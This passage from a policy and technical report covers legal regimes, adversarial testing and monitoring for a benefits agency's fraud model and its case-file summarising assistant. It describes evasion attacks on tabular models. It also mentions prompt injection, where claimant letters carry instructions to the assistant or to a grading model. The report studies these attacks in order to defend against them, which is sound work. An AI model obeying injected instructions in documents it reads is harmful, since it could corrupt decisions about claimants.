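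The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of the new term. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* notes that the scope of federal law will change only if Congress amends the statutes. Agencies should watch for such an amendment, because a definition written around the most advanced systems could exclude the decision trees that score benefit claims.

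A second order issued the same day sets up America.gov, a conversational portal where people may eventually complete transactions with federal agencies. A benefits agency that joins should add the portal to its map of inputs, because a claim could then pass through a generative system before any official sees it.

The dates in EN 304 223 apply only to standards bodies, which had to adopt it nationally and withdraw conflicting standards by 30 September 2026. No agency has to comply with it. Although it is a European standard, the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it, so meeting it doesn't prove compliance with Article 15.

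### Who checks

In the EU, the provider of a benefits system assesses its own compliance and keeps technical documentation to support the result. National market surveillance authorities can then examine the system. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so an agency's financial risk depends on the country. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office.

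American agencies mostly review their own AI systems. Someone in the agency who didn't develop the system reviews the impact assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The agency must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a wrongly flagged claimant can't rely on it in court.

If the example agency stopped using the model, 5,000 randomly chosen investigations would find about 100 frauds instead of 1,000, at a cost of $2.7 million a year. Its chief AI officer would be tempted to grant a waiver, which OMB allows if meeting a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must certify each waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them. People should be able to opt out where possible,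 but an agency testing a tool on suspected fraudsters is unlikely to offer them that choice.

Nobody enforces the British code or EN 304 223 as such. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to the UK code and to earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies, none of which is law. An agency can still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract. British data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data, whatever software processes it.

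| | EU AI Act | US federal memoranda | UK code and EN 304 223 | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Purpose on a legal list | Output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Organisation's choice or a contract | System assists or replaces an official's judgement |
| Security duty | Resist named attacks, as appropriate | Testing, monitoring and a fail-safe, plus general federal rules | Detailed provisions from design to disposal | Risk assessment and safeguards under government security policy |
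| Predictive and generative systems | Same test, with extra duties for makers of general-purpose models | Same test, with extra contract terms for language models | Same provisions, but only generative AI named as an example | Same test, which also covers hand-written rules |
| Evidence | Technical documentation and self-assessment | Impact assessment and signed risk acceptance | Audit trail, inventory and test results | Published impact assessment |
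| Enforcement | National authorities | Chief AI officer and OMB | None, except through a contract | Canada's Treasury Board |

### The fraud model under two regimes

A European version of the example agency should treat its fraud model as high-risk and aim to comply by December 2027. Its control table already covers much of Article 15. Comparing wages with tax records addresses evasion, recording the source of each label addresses poisoning, and testing for leaks addresses confidentiality. The agency would still have to state the model's accuracy, assemble the technical documentation and explain why it considers the remaining gaps acceptable. It should keep the table's rows on staff misconduct, even if Article 15 doesn't clearly require them.

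An American version would start from OMB's presumption that fraud detection is high-impact. An investigation is itself an action, and the score is the main reason it happens. The 4,000 honest people flagged each year may face questions and a late payment, which seems significant. The minimum practices should therefore apply, even though the agency could try to rebut the presumption by pointing out that an investigator, not the model, decides whether to stop a payment.

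The two regimes would require similar tests but different documentation. European documentation has to show how the system resists particular attacks. The American impact assessment focuses on purpose, data quality, costs and effects on the public, and an agency could complete it without mentioning poisoning. Attaching the control table to both would save work and add the missing information about attacks to the American assessment.

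### The case-file assistant under the same two regimes

Editing one sentence of the assistant's instructions could change its legal classification. In Europe, a tool that summarises letters for an investigator might qualify for the exemption for preparatory work. If someone changes its instructions so that it also rates how suspicious the claimant seems, it profiles a person, loses the exemption and could become high-risk. Whoever approves changes to the instructions should therefore check the classification each time.

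In the United States, whether the use is high-impact depends on how investigators work. OPM's hiring memorandum of 27 August 2026, as described in MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, gives the clearest account of the "principal basis" test. A summary isn't a principal basis for the decision if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record. If the official approves the AI's output without that review, the output is a principal basis and the use is high-impact. The memorandum applies only to hiring, but it interprets the same OMB test that a benefits agency must use.

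This gives agencies an incentive to promise more review than they deliver. An agency could promise full review to avoid the minimum practices, then give its staff too little time to do it. The Home Office's asylum tool saved 23 minutes per case, but an investigator who reads the full record anyway would save much less. If the system's logs show that nobody opened the original letters in 2,400 of the example agency's 6,000 investigations, 40% of its decisions probably relied on the summary, and the agency should treat the assistant as high-impact.

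OMB presumes that AI translation is high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision. An assistant that translates a claimant's letter for the investigator is therefore presumed high-impact, while one that summarises the same letter in English may not be, even though either could omit a sentence that matters to the decision.

The legal duties that apply to the fraud model can also extend to the assistant, because the assistant's summaries can influence the fraud model's training labels. A provider required to protect its training data against poisoning must therefore consider the letters and summaries those labels are based on, even if the assistant itself is exempt.

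### More guidance for the less consequential system

The example agency's assistant handles far fewer claims than its fraud model, but more rules apply specifically to its type of model. M-25-21 required every federal agency to write a policy on generative AI, but did not require an equivalent policy on predictive models. Another OMB memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, sets contract terms only for large language models, so it doesn't cover the boosted-tree fraud model.

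M-26-04 implements an order that language models should be truthful and politically neutral, a goal that has little to do with security. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, vendors may have to disclose the filters, system prompts and other controls they add to a model. This would help a security team judge what an injected instruction could get past. But Edwards (2026) reports in *White House AI Action Plan* that agencies should avoid forcing vendors to reveal model weights and other sensitive technical details. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers ready-made contract clauses for these terms.

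An agency buying a fraud model has no such template, but it can adapt the idea by asking the supplier for the list of features, the source of the labels, any manual adjustments to scores, and notice of every retraining. A supplier that already sells language models to the government will have staff who answer such questions.

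## Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

An agency has to attack a fraud model to find out whether the protections listed in its contracts and legal documents work. To test for evasion, where someone adjusts a claim to get a lower score, testers take fraudulent records the model flags, alter them as a fraudster might, and count how many it still flags. The result depends heavily on which alterations the testers allow.

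### How the test method decides the result

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked the same models under different rules in *FraudBench*. They used four public datasets, which cover card payments, online purchases, simulated card payments and loans from the American platform Lending Club. The three types of model were a neural network, boosted trees, and an ensemble that averages both with a simple linear model.

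Every loan record has an amount *L*, a monthly interest rate *r*, a term of *t* months and an instalment, which must equal

*L* × *r*(1 + *r*)^*t* / ((1 + *r*)^*t* − 1).

An attack that ignores this formula might lower the instalment without changing the rest of the record, and a routine check would reject the altered record. Zeng and colleagues first let the attack slightly change any field of the neural network's input, then discarded the invalid records. On average, only 3.7 of the records that changed the model's answer were valid, about one in a thousand, so a tester who stopped there would probably have called the model safe.

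The researchers then recalculated the instalment after every step of the attack to keep it consistent with the other fields, which raised the number of valid successes to 2,071.0. The number rose again, to 2,832.3, when they also restricted the attack to fields a borrower can influence, such as income and the purpose of the loan. Before this restriction, 22% of the altered records still broke some rule, and afterwards none did. The attack probably did better with fewer options because it no longer wasted steps on fields where changes produce impossible records.

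In the online-purchase data, the restriction had the opposite effect. Requiring the attack to respect categories (a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard) raised valid successes from 0 to 93.7, but limiting it to fields a buyer controls cut them to 4.3. That model relied mostly on fields buyers can't change. An agency can't tell in advance which of the two datasets its own claims resemble, so it has to include both the validity rules and the limits on which fields an attacker can change in its tests.

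FraudBench counts an attack as successful if it changes the model's answer, even if the change makes a good borrower look bad. A benefits agency should count only the attacks that keep fraudulent claims off the investigation list.

### Choosing an attack for tree models

These counts all come from the neural network. The attack calculates which small change to each field would move the score most, which doesn't work on decision trees because their scores stay flat between steps. Zeng and colleagues therefore attacked the boosted trees only with methods that send queries, and didn't build the validity rules into those attacks. As a result, they report no equally realistic figure for boosted trees, the type of model Rotterdam used.

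Testing a tree model with an unsuitable attack can make it look much more robust than it is. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked boosted trees that detect phishing web addresses. One method, ZOO, makes small changes to one field at a time to estimate the slope of the model's score. Where the score is flat, these changes have no effect, so they gave ZOO no direction to follow, and the model's average accuracy across attack strengths stayed at 0.98. Square Attack, which tries random changes to several fields and keeps the ones that help, cut that average to 0.36. It used 150 queries, while ZOO used 980 at each attack strength.

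Square Attack can also miss weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues scored models by PR-AUC, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. On real card payments, the boosted trees scored 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, a method that uses only the model's final answer. HopSkipJump was only a partial cross-check in the study, but the difference is large enough that an agency should try at least two unrelated methods and plan for the worse result.

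Attacks can distort a model's explanations even when they fail to change its answer. Rajhans and Khawarev found that ZOO's changes to the data mostly failed to change the model's answer but still shifted the weight the explanation software assigned to each field. An agency that shows investigators the reasons for a flag should therefore test those reasons as well as the score.

Replacing the trees with a newer type of model may not help. According to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), models already trained on many tables were generally easier to evade than the best conventional ones.

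### Training on altered records

Adversarial training adds altered records with correct labels to the training data, so the model learns to recognise manipulated cases. It was the strongest defence Zeng and colleagues tested on the neural network. On the loan data, the attack cut the network's PR-AUC from 0.308 to 0.105, about half the score of a random ranking, and adversarial training raised it to 0.316. The gains were smaller on online purchases (0.412 to 0.453) and simulated card payments (0.501 to 0.577), and there was no gain on real card payments.

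Clipping, which pulls extreme values back to a limit, made no difference on the loan data and lowered the score on the other three datasets. The limit was three standard deviations from the average, but the attack moved each field by only about 0.1 standard deviations, so most altered values stayed well within it. Averaging several models worked well on real card payments but badly on online purchases, where it scored 0.030.

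Adversarial training can also fail against an attack it didn't prepare for. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained models on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans and let attacks change only what an applicant might plausibly manipulate, such as income, debts, the loan's purpose and the postcode. The table gives the share of defaults that their transformer, a type of neural network, caught:

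| Added to the training data | Unaltered loans | Fixed-size changes (FGSM) | Random extreme values | Smallest change that works (DeepFool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.9% | 65.6% | 73.9% | 50.5% |
| Fixed-size changes | 68.4% | 94.4% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| Random extreme values | 72.5% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 46.7% |
| Smallest changes | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| A mixture | 75.0% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 75.6% |

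The mixture was the best choice overall and barely reduced performance on unaltered loans. A model trained only on fixed-size changes would have looked excellent to a tester who used the same attack, but it missed more defaults on unaltered loans than it had before that training.

A model that catches 94.4% of defaults under attack but only 68.4% without one should raise suspicion. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts the chosen fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The results for repaid loans didn't change under this attack, so it apparently altered only the defaults, and the model could identify them by the shift. Real applicants wouldn't all adjust their figures by the same amount.

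Training a fraud model on altered copies of past frauds could harm honest benefit claimants. Suppose developers copy 1,000 confirmed frauds, lower the declared earnings in each copy and label the copies "fraud". The next model may learn that low earnings are a sign of fraud and flag the poorest honest claimants. Developers should make the same changes to some honest claims, keep the label "no fraud", and compare how often the new model flags honest people at each income level. They also need to test whether the method helps at all, since neither study applied it to boosted trees.

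### What loan and card data can show

Public financial data is useful for comparing test methods. Tests on it can show that filtering out invalid records afterwards makes a system seem safer than it is, or that a defence fails against an attack it should have stopped. Agencies can also practise on this data without exposing claimants' records.

FraudBench can't measure how much benefit fraud would get past an agency's model. A borrower who defaults may have told the truth and then lost their job, so a model that predicts default isn't detecting lies. Loan records also cover only people whose applications the lender accepted. Card companies hear from customers who notice a payment they didn't make, but nobody complains about a false benefit claim that the agency pays. The meanings of most fields in the real card data are undisclosed, so nobody can write validity rules for them. One of the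 four datasets is simulated.

The wider research has similar gaps. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 kept altered records within at least some validity rules, but only 11 considered whether a record would look believable to a person. Only 19 tried their attack against a defended model. One measured success by the money a bank would lose, and financial loss is the measure an agency most needs. Published results can help an agency choose which attacks to test, but it needs its own claims to set a pass mark.

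### A test plan for the example agency

The agency should settle the following in order, before the developers see any results:

1. List the fields an attacker controls. For a lone applicant, these are declared earnings and household members. A fraud group can also choose the identity and the address, and a dishonest caseworker can change ratings.
2. Write down the valid range of each field and the links between fields. Earnings can't be negative, for example, and the number of dependants can't exceed the size of the household.
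3. Set a query budget for each attacker. A lone applicant gets one try, a group gets 100 claims and learns only which were paid, and an employee with a test copy gets 1,000 queries and sees exact scores.
4. Choose the measures. The main one is how many known frauds stay among the 5,000 highest scores after the alterations. The report should also give the number of valid successes, the share of altered records that are valid and the recall without an attack.
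5. Fix the pass mark.
6. Repeat the whole test after each retraining, because the steps in the trees move, and after any change to the claim form.

The agency should base the pass mark on the loss it is willing to accept. Suppose it accepts an extra $150,000 a year, which equals 50 frauds, and expects a fifth of fraudsters to find the best adjustment. To keep extra misses to 50, the adjustment may let at most 250 of last year's 1,000 confirmed frauds escape flagging, so at least 750 must stay flagged. The result depends most on the guess about how many fraudsters will adjust. If half of them did, the pass mark would have to be 900.

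The number of test claims also matters. With a pass mark of 80 out of 100, a model that catches 75% of altered claims on average would pass about 15% of the time. With a pass mark of 800 out of 1,000, it would almost never pass.

The 1,000 confirmed frauds are all cases that the current model or its predecessor caught, so the test can't measure how the model handles the kinds of fraud it already misses. The agency should add the frauds that only random checks found, even though there are only about ten a year. It should also ask a few experienced caseworkers to invent false claims, because they know which lies people actually tell. Software searches instead for the smallest numerical change that would get a claim past the model.

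### How tests of a generative system differ

Testers can list the fields of a claim, but they can't list every letter a claimant might write to an assistant that summarises case files, so the test set has to be a sample. It should include ordinary, confusing and forged letters, and some that contain instructions to the system (prompt injection). Passing the test shows only that the system coped with letters like these. Testers should write new letters for every round, because developers tend to fix the exact wording that failed last time.

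The assistant can also produce different summaries of the same letter from one run to the next. If a letter makes it leave out a bank deposit in 5% of runs, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. Twenty runs have a 64% chance of revealing it, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. Testing 200 letters with 60 runs each produces 12,000 summaries, so the agency may want to reserve 60 runs for the letters that could do the most damage.

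Judging whether a summary is fair is more subjective than checking whether a claim stays on the list, so two people should grade a sample of summaries independently. If they often disagree, the grading instructions need revising before the results can be relied on. A second language model can grade the rest cheaply, but it may miss the same errors as the first, and if it reads the claimant's letter, the same planted instruction can manipulate it.

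Testers can detect some failures without a judge. For example, they can put an invented phone number in one file and have ordinary software search for it in the summaries of every other file. They can also check the logs for attempts to send a message or open a second case. The agency should set separate pass marks for these failures, because one leaked file may matter more than ten clumsy summaries.

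### Telling evasion from a fall in fraud

A model that passes every test can still fail later, when claimants find a way to evade it that the testers didn't think of. The quickest warning is a fall in precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, though this shows up only as investigators close cases. If evasion cuts the example agency's recall from 50% to 20%, the 5,000 flagged claims contain 400 frauds instead of 1,000, and precision falls from 20% to 8%. In a month, investigators would find about 33 frauds among 417 flagged claims instead of about 83, far too large a difference to be chance.

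Precision would also fall to 8% if the number of fraudulent claims fell from 2,000 to 800 and the model worked as well as ever. A manager might then report a success when the agency is in fact losing another $1.8 million a year. The 1,000 random checks can tell the two explanations apart:

| | Normal year | Evasion | Less fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Recall | 50% | 20% | 50% |
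| Precision | 20% | 8% | 8% |
| Frauds among 1,000 random checks | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Of these, missed by the model | 10 | 16 | 4 |

These are averages, and real counts vary. If the checks find 20 frauds, 16 misses would be strong evidence of a problem, because with recall still at 50% that many would occur only about 0.6% of the time. But an alarm set at 16 would also stay silent in many years when evasion really had cut recall to 20%:

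| Alarm when the model misses at least | False alarm if recall is still 50% | Chance of detection if recall is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 5.8% | 91% |
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 80% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 63% |

Setting the alarm at 14 or 15 is probably better, because a missed attack could do far more harm than the few weeks of extra checking that a false alarm would require.

Random checks take a year to find 20 frauds, which is too long to wait for evidence that the model has got worse. One quarter's checks find about five, and a model that had not got worse would still miss all five 3% of the time. The agency can instead use a sharp drop in precision, the share of flagged claims that prove fraudulent, as a trigger for more random checks. Over the next four months, managers then move 1,000 investigations from the bottom of the flagged list to claims chosen at random. They miss some frauds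 they would otherwise have caught, but they collect a year's worth of evidence.

The random checks may also point to a cause other than fraudsters. If different investigators handle these checks and find the usual number of frauds, and the model flagged the usual half of them, then the model is working and the regular investigators may be missing or hiding fraud. A failed data feed can also lower recall, so someone should check the inputs on the first day. Simple statistics are often enough, such as the share of claims with no savings or the average gap between declared wages and tax records.

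### Human review as a control

Investigators provide little protection against evasion, though agencies often describe them as the last safeguard against a bad score. They review flagged claims, and a successful evader isn't flagged. They can protect honest people whom the model wrongly flags and catch fraudulent claims that it still flags, but only if they judge the file for themselves.

Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, raises the usual concern that fraud examiners may rely too much on an AI system's risk score. He also warns that they may drift towards familiar fraud patterns, and urges agencies to design systems with these habits in mind. His article is an argument and reports no experiment. The best field evidence comes from child protection and is more mixed.

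*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The transcripts covered 207 reports, and the county chose at random which teams saw a risk score from 1 to 20. Caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle and explained away scores they disagreed with. A high score changed their decision in only two cases.

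Two other field experiments suggest that scores can help staff without replacing their judgement. In a trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, supervisors received a score with the usual records (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed. In *Better Together?* (2025), workers with access to a score didn't investigate more of the highest-scoring children, but the ones they did investigate were more vulnerable.

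So staff don't always follow a score blindly. But nobody in these experiments was trying to manipulate the score, and the Colorado teams discussed about five reports per meeting, while each investigator at the example agency handles 300 cases a year, mostly alone. The Colorado results also suggest a weakness that an attacker could use, because a fraudster doesn't need a very low score if staff ignore middling ones.

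False alarms could wear investigators down, although none of these experiments measured that. At 20% precision, 80% of flagged claims are honest, and the evasion in the example raises that to 92%. An investigator who has just cleared twenty honest people may check the next file less carefully. Investigators would then find even fewer frauds, and the ones they missed would enter the training table wrongly labelled "no fraud". An attacker could cause the same fatigue deliberately by submitting decoy claims.

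The agency can measure how attentively investigators review claims by planting test files. Suppose supervisors slip 60 invented fraudulent claims into the queue each year, three per investigator, and remove them before anyone pays the claims or trains a model on the results. If investigators catch 54, review is working fairly well, but if they catch only 40, the agency has a problem that changing the model won't fix. Three files are far too few to judge one investigator. The agency should tell staff about the tests in advance.

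An agency can use its existing records to check whether pressure to clear queues is affecting investigations. If software assigns cases at random, the share with fraud shouldn't depend on the backlog. Suppose investigators find 80 frauds in 400 cases when the queue is short but 48 in 400 when it's long. The simplest explanation is that they are hurrying when the queue is long. Managers should lower the number of flags until staff can examine them properly, since rushed investigations can harm honest claimants and still miss fraud.

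*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six American systems, judges whether oversight is more than nominal by how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations. The rejection rate is a useful first measure for an assistant that proposes refusals. If officials reject 2 of 1,000 proposals, they may be approving without reading, or the proposals may be very good. Planting 20 wrong proposals and counting how many the officials reject would show which.

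### Medicare and student aid

At a webinar reported by MeriTalk, US Medicare officials said that when one of the agency's more than 300 models raises an alert about a healthcare provider, investigators combine it with other analysis before deciding whether to act. The agency can suspend payments while it investigates a credible allegation of fraud.

An agency that runs 300 models needs to plan for false alarms. If each model had one check a year with a 0.6% false-alarm rate, about two checks a year would raise an alarm when nothing was wrong. At a 5.8% rate, about 17 would. The agency needs a team to follow up alarms, and it may have to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm about its less important models.

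Medicare reported $41.9 billion in savings from its work against fraud and improper payments in fiscal 2025. Avoided costs, which include automatic denials of claims, made up 68% of the total. The savings figure is a poor measure of recall (the share of fraud detected) because it counts money the agency kept and omits fraud the agency never noticed. It might also include valid claims that a system wrongly denied, unless someone corrects the record.

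The student-aid office screens aid applications in real time, and applicants it flags can prove their identity with further documents. Colleges then tell the office which fraudulent applicants are getting through and whether the settings are blocking eligible students, and the office can adjust how sensitive the screening is. Colleges deal with students directly, so they may notice that one doesn't exist. Their feedback covers both missed fraud and wrongly blocked students, which neither precision alone nor Medicare's savings figure does.

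College feedback isn't a random sample, and colleges may be more likely to report a genuine student who was held up than a fake one whose fees arrive on time. A benefits agency could set up a similar channel with landlords' associations or advice centres, but it should treat their reports as leads and rely on the random checks for measurement.

### Responding to an attack

When monitoring points to an attack, the agency should stop retraining immediately, because recently labelled cases may include frauds that investigators cleared or never saw. It should also suspend scheduled deletions and copy the current model, training table, settings and access logs to separate storage before anyone repairs the system. Restoring a clean version first may erase the only evidence of who changed the old one.

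Switching the model off isn't always right. Even with recall at 20%, the example agency's model finds 400 frauds in 5,000 investigations, while random selection would find about 100. If claimants are evading the model but nobody has tampered with it, the agency can keep using it, investigate more claims at random and require tax records for the field that people are falsifying. If someone may have altered the model or its data, or if the model is flagging honest people for investigation without good reason, the agency should fall back on random selection and simple manual checks until it knows more. Staff should practise this fallback in advance and have a written list of who can order it.

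Restoring an earlier model can undo poisoning or tampering if the copy predates the attack. It does much less against evasion, because successive models often use many of the same fields, as Rotterdam's did, and a method that evades the current model may also evade the previous one. Before switching back, developers should run the old model on the suspicious claims to see whether it flags them. They can resume retraining once investigators have rechecked the doubtful labels.

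The agency also has to look for honest people the attack harmed. Suppose someone corrupts the savings feed, 300 honest claimants appear to have too much money, and the agency refuses 100 of them. It shouldn't wait for appeals, because if only 30 people appeal, the other 70 lose $210,000 between them. Staff should rerun every claim from the affected period with correct data, list the people whose result changes, read each refused file, and contact the claimants directly. The agency should stop collecting debts based on those decisions until this work is finished.

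Correcting wrong decisions can be a large task even when no attacker caused them. Australia's Robodebt programme used automated data matching to demand repayment of supposed welfare overpayments. By the time the government scrapped it, nearly 381,000 people had received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero, according to Moynihan's *Robodebt*. In one case in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, a system made automated fraud findings from 2013 to 2015, and courts and lawmakers took from 2017 to 2024 to reverse them. The example agency should pay each person the missing $3,000, plus any late fees the refusal caused, as soon as it confirms the mistake, even if it hasn't yet found out who corrupted the feed.
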